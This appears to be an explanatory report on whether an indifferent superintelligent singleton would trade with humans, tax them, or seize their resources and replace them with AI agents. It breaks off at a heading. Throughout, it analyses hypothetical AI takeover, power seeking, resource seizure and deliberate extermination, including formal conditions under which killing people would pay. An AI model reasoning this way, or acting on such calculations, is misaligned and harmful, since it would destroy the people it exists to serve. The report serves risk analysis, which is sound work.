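# Would a superintelligent singleton exterminate humans, trade with them, or replace them with AI agents?

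## The question and the choices open to a singleton

A superintelligent singleton is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field and that no rival can challenge. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such an AI would do with humanity if nothing in its goals favoured people. Some expect it to take the energy, land and matter that humans depend on and give them to machines that make better use of them. Others expect trade, abundance or some kind of cooperation to leave the AI with no reason to kill anyone.

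### What the question supposes

*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Such an AI would be better than people at the work they might hope to sell to it, and its social skills would make it better at bargaining over the price.

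The term "singleton" is also Bostrom's. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but the dispute is about the case where the agency is an AI. A singleton can still contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal state does. The AI could therefore preside over a world of humans or a world of AI agents, which are AI workers that it builds, copies or employs. Much of the disagreement is about which of these worlds would serve it better.

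An indifferent AI places no value, positive or negative, on human survival for its own sake, but it will keep people alive if that is useful. The usual examples involve goals unrelated to humans. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI care about people. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it does not show that the first superintelligence will be indifferent, and Bostrom allows that designers might manage to build one that values human welfare. An AI with even a faint preference for human survival is not indifferent in this sense, and the answer to this report's question may be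 quite different for it.

The question is therefore what a superintelligence would do if it existed and already held all effective power, perhaps after a takeover (the seizure of that power by AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). People differ a great deal on the separate question of how likely this is. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that Earth-originating life would more likely than not form a singleton of some kind eventually, though he called the matter open. Naudé thought in 2022 that existential risk from AI was still science fiction, but analysed it anyway. Despite this difference, they could agree about what an indifferent singleton would do.

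### Five policies

Once in power, the AI has roughly five policies towards humans to choose from:

1. Trade with them. The AI supplies something people want, such as energy or medicine, in return for labour, goods or land, and people keep enough to live on.
2. Tax them. It takes a share of what people produce and leaves the rest, since ruined subjects would have nothing to hand over next year.
3. Ignore them. It builds its industry wherever that is convenient, and neither attacks people nor protects them.
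4. Kill them incidentally. It takes the farmland, the sunlight or the minerals for its own projects, and people die because they needed the same things.
5. Replace them. It removes humans on purpose, having worked out that AI agents would produce more with the same resources.

A singleton can adopt these policies in sequence. An AI that still depends on human miners and technicians might trade with them for ten years and then replace them, so evidence that it would trade at first is little help in predicting its final policy.

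Ignoring people would be harmless if the AI's industry stayed small. But humans need breathable air, a fairly narrow range of temperatures and sunlight on their crops, and machines need none of these in the same form. Factories and computers give off heat, and solar collectors, on the ground or in orbit, catch light that would otherwise have reached a field. If an AI's industry grows large enough on or near the Earth, it can ruin the human habitat without any decision to harm anyone, and the third policy becomes the fourth. An indifferent AI would spend resources on keeping the planet habitable only if it got something in return.

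Self-defence adds little as a sixth motive, because a singleton can by definition stop any challenge, including the potential threat from humans that Bostrom (2012) notes. It would still have to watch people who can build computers, because they could try to build a second superintelligence. The resources this takes count against every policy that leaves people alive and technically capable, though the amount need not be large.

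### Why resources matter to almost any goal

The resource constraint is that the total supply of energy, matter and land is fixed, so the AI cannot use what humans are using. This matters because more resources help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. More computing power would help it win more games, and money buys computing power, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals, because they are useful means to a very wide range of ends. He also argues that an AI without competitors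 would not necessarily stop at a modest level of wealth. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep devoting resources to rechecking the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

Efficiency makes the conflict worse. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system moves resources between its parts until the last unit given to each part adds the same amount to the system's goal. Suppose a stretch of farmland feeds a thousand people, whose work yields the AI ten units a year of whatever it values, and solar panels on the same land would power AI agents yielding twelve. An indifferent AI that follows the principle would cover the land with panels, unless clearing it would use up more value than the extra two units a year would add. The people's productivity doesn't protect them if another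 use of the resources they live on would yield enough more to justify the switch. The paper also lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources from others, and an indifferent AI would compare these by what each yields.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives exceptions to the argument, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence itself, on which leading arguments for AI takeover rest. Even if resources are useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would exterminate a species to get a little more of them. That also depends on what it would give up by doing so and what alternatives it has. Bostrom thinks it might be possible to arrange things so that promoting human welfare is the AI's best route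 to its goal. But he warns that if circumstances changed, and an AI built to calculate decimals of pi came to expect more of them from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it, the AI would switch at once.

Optimists and pessimists can accept nearly everything in Omohundro and Bostrom and still disagree about whether killing humans would ever benefit an indifferent singleton. Bostrom expects that self-replicating probes would let the AI collect the resources of space with very little effort, and an optimist can point out that the Earth would then be a tiny part of what it held. A pessimist replies that even a tiny part is worth taking if the AI has no reason not to.

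### Where the dispute came from

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, made an early optimistic case in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, arguing that the law of comparative advantage would protect humans. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partners would. Even a party that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something. Hall concluded that AIs far more productive than people would still gain from trade with humans.

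*The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that appeared in revised form in 2016, argues that rational agents trade when they expect to gain more from trade than from coercion. Other animals can do many things that humans find useful, and humans have mostly exploited them by force. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) adds a different objection that doesn't depend on theft. An AI might eliminate its human trading partners to make room for better ones, and then trade with those. Much of the later argument has relied on this idea of replacement.

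Hall's critics assumed that the AI could get its way by force, but people already disagreed about whether any single AI could become that powerful. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its inventions to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. He thought history gave reasons to doubt such plans. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a gifted team that tried to do this. The team lost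 most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains came to dominate the world when Engelbart's team didn't.

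In these exchanges, Yudkowsky also distinguished between an AI's power and its friendliness, a distinction the later debate has needed constantly. When Hanson seemed to treat a dominant competitor as an unfriendly one, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than all others could be perfectly friendly, provided its final values counted against killing people or making them unhappy. An AI's power determines what it can do to humans, but what it would do depends on its goals and what it stands to gain.

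### One ruler or many rivals

The 2008 debate did not settle whether to expect a singleton or a "multipolar" world, in which no single agent takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, cautions that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes does not reflect a consensus that a singleton is more likely, and names Hanson as perhaps the most vocal opponent of that view. Several well-known arguments about what a superintelligence would do with humans work in only one of the two worlds.

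Rivalry between powers gives the weak some protection. Bostrom observed in 2005 that when a single state goes bad, its people may emigrate, and other states may overtake it, invade it or serve as a model for reform. None of these protections exists under a bad singleton. The same problem applies to property rights. In the multipolar world described in the reading-group guide, cheap machine substitutes push human wages down to about the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but humans who own capital become very rich, provided property rights are strongly protected. Rival AIs might want such protection against each other, and humans could benefit from it too. A singleton has no rivals to fear, so it alone decides what a human's title to land is worth.

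On the other hand, competition can displace humans. An AI that leaves good land to people may fall behind a rival that covers the same land with machines. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, a race to colonise space would use up shared resources. A singleton is under no such pressure and can wait, but an indifferent AI would still need a reason to do so.

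In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies ideas about competition between jurisdictions, "all-encompassing interest" and trading on credit, and concludes that an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of full predation under surprisingly weak conditions. Competition between jurisdictions requires at least two rulers, so it cannot restrain a singleton. Encompassing interest is a ruler's stake in the future output of its subjects. A singleton has the strongest such stake, because it has no rival to share the revenue with and so bears the whole loss if it ruins the people who produce it. This argument holds only if humans keep producing something the AI cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.

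Even a singleton might not be sure it is alone. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if an alien civilisation is within reach. He also concedes that an AI unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist would face strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Trade theory includes proofs that exchange benefits both sides, assuming, among other things, that each respects the other's property. Formal models without that assumption can show when a stronger party does better by taking, but the results depend on numbers nobody can measure yet. History provides real encounters between strong and weak peoples, although the strong were also human and could not build substitutes for the people they conquered. Estimates of energy and matter can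 show how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Whether it would accept that loss depends on its motives, where the evidence is mostly philosophical argument, along with experiments on current AI systems, which are far weaker than a superintelligence. Informed people have also given probabilities when asked, but they rely on the same indirect evidence.

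## What trade theory proves, and what changes when the AI can build its own partners

The economic case for expecting an indifferent AI to trade with humans rests on a theorem about countries, which the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817 with an example about England and Portugal. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes a year's labour from 100 men, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it is better at making both. Ricardo explains, in a passage reprinted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, that Portugal would still import English cloth because it can get more cloth by using its capital to make wine and trading the wine than by moving that capital into weaving. If the two quantities exchange one for one, Portugal gets for 80 men's labour the cloth that would have taken it 90, and England gets for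 100 men's labour the wine that would have taken it 120.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses easier numbers in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he argues that the theorem won't save anyone from a superintelligence. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
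|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and receives buns that would have taken it 20 hours. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

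This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to make the other. Making one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as baking 2.25 buns. It takes Sylvania only as long as baking 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and Yudkowsky's price is 2. If Freedonia bargained harder and pushed the price down to 1.5, it would save four hours and Sylvania would save nothing.

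J. Storrs Hall's optimistic argument in effect puts an AI in Freedonia's place and humanity in Sylvania's. The theorem holds however large the gap between them is, as long as the AI's advantage is larger in some goods than in others.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Ricardo compared trade with isolation. Freedonia needs 25 hours with trade and 26 without it, and the theorem guarantees that neither country does worse by trading than it would in isolation. We can't use it to compare trade with robbery, because the calculation assumes that neither country can take the other's land, fuel or tools.

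The calculation also assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Yudkowsky objects that the theorem takes for granted that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". The calculation includes Sylvania's hours of work but leaves out the farmland and firewood that keep its workers alive. This simplification is usually harmless between two human countries, but it matters a great deal if the stronger party could use the farmland and firewood for something else.

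Ricardo knew that his result depended on capital and labour staying where they were. In his chapter on foreign trade, he says that capital moves between London and Yorkshire until profits are equal, but won't necessarily move from England to Holland, Spain or Russia just because profits are higher there. Mises Wire's *Ricardo's Words* quotes his view that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth, and the English capital and labour used to make cloth moved to Portugal. Owners' fear for capital outside their immediate control and people's reluctance to leave the country of their birth discouraged such a move.

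Neither obstacle would hold back a singleton. It controls its whole domain, so it is more like an investor choosing between London and Yorkshire than like Portugal trading with England. If its own machines were better at everything, it would give them the resources. Ricardo's English weavers could have followed the looms to Portugal and worked there, but people couldn't keep working on farmland that had been turned into a data centre.

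### Replacing instead of trading

Yudkowsky's example covers only trade, so the figures in this extension are illustrative and not his. Suppose the food, housing and fuel that sustain Sylvania's people could instead run machines that supply 50 hours of labour per round of production, as productive as Freedonia's own. Replacing the Sylvanians would give Freedonia those 50 hours, enough to make 187 buns or 83 hot dogs, but it would lose the one hour that trade saves, for a net gain of 49 hours per round. If conquering Sylvania and building the machines took 1,000 hours, Freedonia would recover them by the twenty-first round.

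The result does not depend much on the figure of 50. If the machines were so wasteful that Sylvania's resources supported only five hours of work, Freedonia would still gain more from them than the four hours it could save by trading on the best possible terms. This comparison leaves out the effort spent on conquest, which would take far longer to recover at five hours than at 50.

This objection predates Yudkowsky's essay. In a 2010 online forum discussion about whether a clever AI would see the value of comparative advantage, one participant answered that the theorem shows why using an inefficient agent is better than ignoring it. But if the AI can convert the agent into something more efficient with few resources, he argued, the relevant comparison is between using the agent and converting it. He added that present-day societies mostly can't do this to one another, so economists have been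 right to leave that option out. Sotala and Yampolskiy later put the same objection in terms of finding a better trading partner, and pointed out that humans already do something similar to other species. People clear forests to build homes because the animals living there are worth less to them than room for more people.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, both sides gain. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one.

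According to the essay, if the person makes a hundred videos a day and the universe lasts for one day, the AI would try to seize the person's energy once its chance of success reached one in fifty thousand. That threshold seems too low. The energy at stake is a million joules, enough for 50,000 videos, so a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of getting it is worth one video, or 20 joules. A failed attempt would presumably end the day's trade, which saves the AI 10 joules on each of a hundred videos, or 1,000 joules in all. The AI therefore breaks even when its chance of success is 1,000 in a million, or one in a thousand.

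This correction barely helps the optimist's case, since few people would feel safe because an AI had slightly less than one chance in a thousand of robbing them. It does affect the essay's further claim that the AI would accept longer odds if the universe lasted longer. More days raise the value of the trade and of the energy in the same proportion, so the break-even odds stay at one in a thousand unless the attempt uses up a fixed amount of resources that the AI can spread over more days. The essay is right that greater efficiency makes the AI more willing to gamble. If the AI could make everything for a tenth of the energy, trade would save it only 1 joule per video, and it would take the gamble at one chance in ten thousand. A singleton wouldn't be gambling at all, because by definition nobody could stop it.

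The general condition for replacement can be written as an inequality:

$$V - (S + B + L) > G + H$$

All six quantities are in units of whatever the AI values, added up over the same stretch of time:

- V is what the AI could produce with the resources that humans now hold.
- S is the cost of seizing them.
- B is the cost of building AI agents to use them.
- L is the cost of keeping those agents loyal, including any losses if they are not.
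- G is what the AI gains from trade with humans.
- H is whatever value the AI places on humans for their own sake.

For an indifferent AI, H is zero. If the AI cared slightly about humans, H might be enough to decide the matter, since by Yudkowsky's own estimate the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

### How much trade with humans could be worth

The AI's bargaining skill affects its share of the gains from trade, but G can't exceed what the AI would have used to make the good itself. Fifteen hot dogs take Freedonia nine hours to make, so they are worth at most nine hours to it, even as a gift. A cat video that the AI could make with 20 joules is worth at most 20 joules to it, even if a person used thousands of joules to make it.

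So V is larger than G whenever the AI could make everything it gets from humans with fewer resources than humans use up. It could take those resources, make the same goods, and have resources left over. Absolute advantage therefore matters here, although it doesn't in Ricardo's comparison. The same ceiling applies if the AI taxes humans or forces them to work instead of trading with them. What the AI would lose by switching (S, B and L) could still save people, as could some good that it would need a lot of resources to make for itself.

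To illustrate how hard it would be to find such a good, Yudkowsky imagines someone hoping to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if the seller has a cookie and Arnault would get more than $77 of value from it, he will pay that much only if he can't buy one for less elsewhere. An AI that can build its own agents could get nearly everything people sell from those agents instead.

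One participant in the 2010 discussion argued that a far-sighted AI would keep cooperating with humans, because only a short-sighted agent would give up an endless series of exchanges for a single gain. This would be a good reply if seizing farmland brought only a single gain, but land the AI converted to its own use would also go on producing indefinitely. A patient AI would compare the two endless streams of output and choose the larger, and the one-off costs of seizure and construction would matter less to it than to an impatient one. In the economist Henry Thompson's model, people can deter a patient AI by threatening to produce less in future, but the threat works only while the AI wants what they would have produced.

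Trading also takes time and energy, which come out of G. Somebody has to work out what is for sale, agree on a price, check the goods and deliver them. People talk slowly, and the AI might have to leave other work idle while it waited for an answer. In the cat-video example, the AI saves 10 joules per trade, about enough to run a one-watt radio for ten seconds. If the conversation used more than that, the AI would lose by trading. A more efficient AI would save less on each trade, but people would take just as long to answer.

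Defenders of trade sometimes draw the opposite lesson from transaction costs. They argue that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer or keep an agreement, and that humans' much greater power, the usual pessimistic explanation, has little to do with it. If ants could do these things, people might pay them in sugar for useful jobs. In another version of the argument, if mosquitoes could promise never to bite anyone, supplying them with stored blood might well be cheaper than trying to wipe them out. Humans can talk and make promises, so on this view they are much better placed than insects to trade with a superintelligence.

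The reply shows that a large gap in power doesn't rule out trade, and pessimists who rely on the ants alone should accept this. But the mosquito bargain is attractive because people want mosquitoes to stop biting and don't want the resources mosquitoes use. If the bargain meant giving up land that would otherwise grow food, a promise not to bite would no longer obviously be worth more than the land.

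### Wages too low to live on

Even if trade continues, people may not earn enough to survive. The AI won't pay more for a good than it would spend on making it. In the cat-video example, it would pay at most four hamburgers per video, because making four hamburgers takes 20 joules, the same as making the video itself. Whether a person can live on this depends on how many videos they can make and how much they need to eat, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough.

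The figure in Yudkowsky's essay of about 100 watts for a human body, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, gives a rough threshold for real humans. If an AI agent could do a person's daily work on less energy than that, an AI that valued all energy equally would not pay the person enough to cover the energy in their food. The true threshold is less favourable to humans, because crops capture only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them and people need more than food. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that technology can push wages below the level needed for survival, citing horses as the precedent.

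People could in principle live on their property instead of their wages. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a suggestion, which goes back to Robin Hanson, that AIs might let humanity retire on its savings. Humans don't kill the old when they stop working, even though the young could band together and take their wealth, and perhaps AIs would treat humanity the same way. The comparison is weak for a singleton. Young people expect to be old one day, they often love someone who already is, and they live under laws that also protect their own property. A singleton has no such reasons to leave the savings alone, unless its designers gave it some.

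### Seizing the resources and building the workers

War between nations is a poor guide to the size of S. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives several reasons why strong countries don't simply invade weak ones. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything. Most of what an invader could gain lies in the population and infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild and bring over to its side. The invader would suffer damage, its leaders rarely plan for the distant future, and its own elites and voters might refuse to go along. Most of these obstacles would be small for a singleton. It would have no voters to answer to and no army to fear, and it wouldn't need the population's cooperation if it meant to use AI agents. It would still have to clear the land and dismantle or convert whatever stood on it.

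The AI might not need open force to take what people have, because trade itself could be an easy way to do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI that respected property rights to the letter could still manipulate people into bad decisions or sell them addictive substances, until a long series of voluntary trades had left them with almost nothing.

B includes the hardware that AI agents run on and the power stations and factories that supply it. The software is close to free because a trained agent can be copied with all its skills, while a human replacement takes twenty years to raise and train. The hardware could be expensive for a long time. If chip factories still depended on human engineers, B would be enormous, because killing the engineers would mean doing without chips. This is the strongest reason to expect an early period of trade, and it holds until AI agents can build and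 repair their own equipment.

### Whether the AI could trust its replacements

The economist Joshua Gans used L to argue that AIs might police themselves. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) considers Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up taking everything to make more. The paper appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2018 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

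Gans borrows a model called the jungle economy from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which there is no voluntary exchange and each agent can take all the resources of anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and agents can't form coalitions. If the paperclip AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything. Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. If each further bit of strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI keeps adding strength until it is the strongest agent, so up to this point the model reproduces the usual fear that the AI would take everything.

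He also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. To become stronger, the paperclip AI must therefore switch on a second AI whose goal is power. That AI will be stronger than its maker and will take all the resources, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this because it is in the same position as a human deciding whether to switch on a dangerous AI, so it never switches on the second one. It stays weak, gets its resources by voluntary trade, and leaves humans no worse off.

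Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could solve this problem by giving its offspring the goal of fetching resources and handing them over. The offspring could never be certain that it had finished, and it couldn't undo a decision to switch itself off, so it would keep running and gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips.

Gans acknowledges that his argument fails if an AI can grow more capable while keeping its original goals. Such an AI wouldn't need an independent specialist, and the jungle result would return, with the AI as the strongest agent. He doesn't claim to know whether this is possible. In his VoxEU column *AI and the paperclip problem*, he warns that the greater danger may be a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

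Even if we accept both of Gans's assumptions, his argument fails when the possible gain from seeking power justifies the AI's risk of losing control. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make a thousand paperclips if it stays weak and a trillion if it gains power and keeps control. If it only wants as many paperclips as possible, it should take any chance better than one in a billion of keeping control. Gans avoids this problem by treating the loss of control as certain.

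A more basic difficulty is that Gans explains why an AI might never seize power, while a singleton already has it. The agents that would replace humans need to run solar farms and racks of computers, which doesn't require them to be stronger than the singleton. Gans allows for such workers: his paperclip AI switches on research AIs because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. So in his model, a singleton could staff the whole Earth with specialists as long as it kept each one weak. But this reasoning relies on his assumption that agents can't form coalitions, and a billion weak agents might be powerful if they acted together.

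A singleton also has more to lose than Gans's paperclip AI. Suppose that human-held resources equal a billionth of what it controls. Taking them would be a mistake if the extra agents needed to run them added more than about one in a billion to its chance of losing the rest. But the singleton would already have agents running everything else it owned. If the danger came from a flaw in their design, every copy would share it, and a billionth more copies would hardly change the risk. Leaving humans in place is also risky, since they might build a rival. Loyalty problems are therefore a good reason for a singleton to build agents carefully, but a much weaker reason to prefer human workers to the agents it already has.

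### Would a singleton trade with its own agents at all?

Trade needs at least two parties who want different things. If a singleton's agents are copies of it with the same goal, they have nothing to bargain over. A copy that wants paperclips will hand over all its output without being paid, because a paperclip counts the same for it wherever it is made. The singleton still has to decide which copy gets which resources, but it can plan this centrally, as a firm does internally. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that when minds can copy themselves and communicate perfectly, it might be better to see the copies as parts of one whole than as separate individuals.

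If that is right, "a better trading partner" understates the problem for humans, because a better partner would still take a share of the gains from trade. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the two countries a total of six hours, and Sylvania keeps five. Machines that shared Freedonia's aims would keep only what they needed to run. Human workers would then compete with labour that costs only its upkeep and has no interests of its own to bargain for.

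The reply depends on what kind of goal the AI has. Copies agree about a goal that concerns the world, such as the number of paperclips in it. But if an AI wants resources for its own use, its copy wants them for the copy's own use, and the two are rivals from the start. Copies that begin with the same goal might also come to have different ones as they learn from different work, which is close to the worry Gans leaves open. A singleton in this position would have to watch its agents or pay them, and L would no longer be negligible. But it could use simple machines with no goals for most of the work and design its other agents to be content with very little.

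Hall expected AIs to trade with each other for a different reason. As Sotala and Yampolskiy report his view, an AI that put all its resources into improving itself alone would fall behind, so it should specialise in what it did well and buy the rest. Humans benefit from specialising partly because skills are slow to learn and can't be copied from one person to another. AI agents could copy skills directly, which removes much of the reason to specialise. If they did specialise, they could trade with each other rather than with humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a community of AIs trading among themselves could improve rapidly and leave humans behind.

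### When computing power is scarce

The best defence of human labour is that the AI's computing power will be limited. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything, because the owners of that limited computing power will put it to its most valuable uses. An article on the economics site Econlib similarly argues that human workers are limited by time and AIs by computing power, and that these constraints are different enough for people to still have a role.

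Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 by designing drugs for an hour on a large cluster of computers. In the same hour, it could do bookkeeping that would take an accountant ten hours. The AI is faster, but using the cluster for bookkeeping means giving up $1,000 of drug design, so the cluster's owner would rather hire the accountant at any wage below $100 an hour. Cheaper electricity doesn't change this, because the owner would still be giving up the drug design. The accountant's wage could fall if computers become so plentiful that an extra hour of computing earns much less. If that hour would earn only $50, the accountant could get at most $5 an hour.

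A reply from the same year, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, objects that the model's simplifying assumptions break down far from the situation it was designed for. The most important is probably that the number of workers on each side is fixed. Ricardo's England can't double its population just because Portugal pays well for cloth, but the owner of a profitable AI can buy more chips to run more copies of it. Smith himself accepts that comparative advantage might not save people if they had to outbid AIs for the energy and land they need to live.

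The argument resumed in 2025, when Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, put a tool online that divides work between ten humans and ten AIs according to comparative advantage. One critic complained that it left people making craft furniture and giving each other therapy, neither of which an AI would want to buy, and that nothing would keep the number of AIs at ten. Another critic thought that comparative advantage always applies, and that it was a mistake to claim otherwise, but that the resulting wage can still fall to nearly nothing. Krier had himself said that comparative advantage would not be enough to ensure that people flourished.

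By 2026 the defenders were making a narrower claim. When Smith reposted his essay that year, he stressed that he had only ever said it was possible for people to keep plentiful, well-paid jobs however good AI became. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026), a reply to the writer David Oks, grants that some human labour would stay valuable, but objects that this implies nothing about how many jobs there would be, what they would pay or who would get the gains.

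These exchanges are mostly about labour markets with laws and many owners. For a singleton, scarce computing power is a reason to use human labour, but it can also be a reason to take human resources. Which reason matters more depends on why computing power is scarce. If the AI is short of chip factories and the know-how to build them, taking farmland won't help, and people who can do useful work in the meantime are worth feeding. If it has plenty of factories but is short of energy and sites, each additional data centre is worth a great deal, and so is the land people live on. Smith's argument describes the first situation well. A singleton that had learned to build chips without human help would be in the second for as long as its computers could use more energy and land than it had within reach.

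## Formal models of trading, taxing and taking

Several formal models include theft, which Ricardo's theorem leaves out. They reach very different conclusions about a powerful AI, mostly because they make different assumptions about what it could get from people's land and energy once the people were gone.

### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to turn Omohundro's informal argument about resources into mathematics. They imagine a universe divided into separate regions, one of which contains humanity. At each step, an AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Each action changes the region's state and returns some resources, possibly more than the AI put in. Some actions require particular resources, so resources gained in one region let the AI do more in others.

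The AI cares about the final state of the universe, which it values by adding up the regions:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i} U_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the final state of region $i$, and $U_i(x_i)$ is how much the AI values that state. The AI picks whichever feasible plan leads to the highest total. The proofs use three definitions:

- The AI is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value for every possible state of the region.
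- An action is null if it produces no new resources. If $R$ is the set of resources the AI puts into the region and $R'$ is the set it gets back, then $R' \subseteq R$.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action gives back everything the AI put in ($R \subseteq R'$) and at least one action gives back something new.

Suppose the AI is indifferent to what happens in the human region, and let $u$ be the most value it could achieve in the other regions without extracting new resources from the human region. If a cheap lunch in the human region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than $u$ in the other regions, without using resources the plan needs there, then every optimal plan includes at least one action that extracts new resources from the human region. This is because a plan that extracts nothing achieves at most $u$ in the other regions, and the human region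 counts for the same amount whatever happens to it, so the plan with the cheap lunch is worth more.

Another theorem covers an AI that does care about the human region. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference that the state of this region can make to the total, and $U'$ is what the extracted resources would let the AI achieve elsewhere, the AI still extracts them whenever

$$U' > u + \Delta$$

These theorems prove less than they seem to, because an AI can also extract resources through trade. An AI that sells people medicine for copper gains new resources from the human region, so it could satisfy the theorem by trading peacefully forever. The definition of a cheap lunch also leaves out any losses from conquest that the AI never recovers.

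Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an AI will trade with humans only as long as trade brings in more than force does. This follows from the assumption that the AI always picks the best plan, which leaves open which plan is best. They think trade would be the easiest way to get resources from people only if the AI were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it could gain far more by, say, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories, and humans couldn't stop it, it would do so with little regard for whether the biosphere stayed habitable.

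They argue that plentiful energy in space wouldn't change this, because an AI that builds solar panels in the asteroid belt can also strip the Earth, and will do so unless it would lose more than it gained.

In their toy example, the Bit Universe, every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered and useless. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by how much a 1 counts in each region. If the human region has a weight of zero and the other regions have enough 0s to use the energy on, the AI burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

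Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the human region starts as 1011 and the only other region starts as 0000.

| Weight on human region | Weight on other region | Human region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 1 | 3 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 3 | 1 | 1111 | a single 1 |

An AI that gives the human region zero or too little weight burns it for fuel, and one that gives it a high weight fills it with 1s. Either way, if the people who lived there wanted to keep 1011, they lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same lesson for real humans, whose preferences are complicated and unlikely to match an AI's idea of a good region. But the AI can't trade for energy in the Bit Universe, because burning bits is the only source of it.

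### Objections to the theorems

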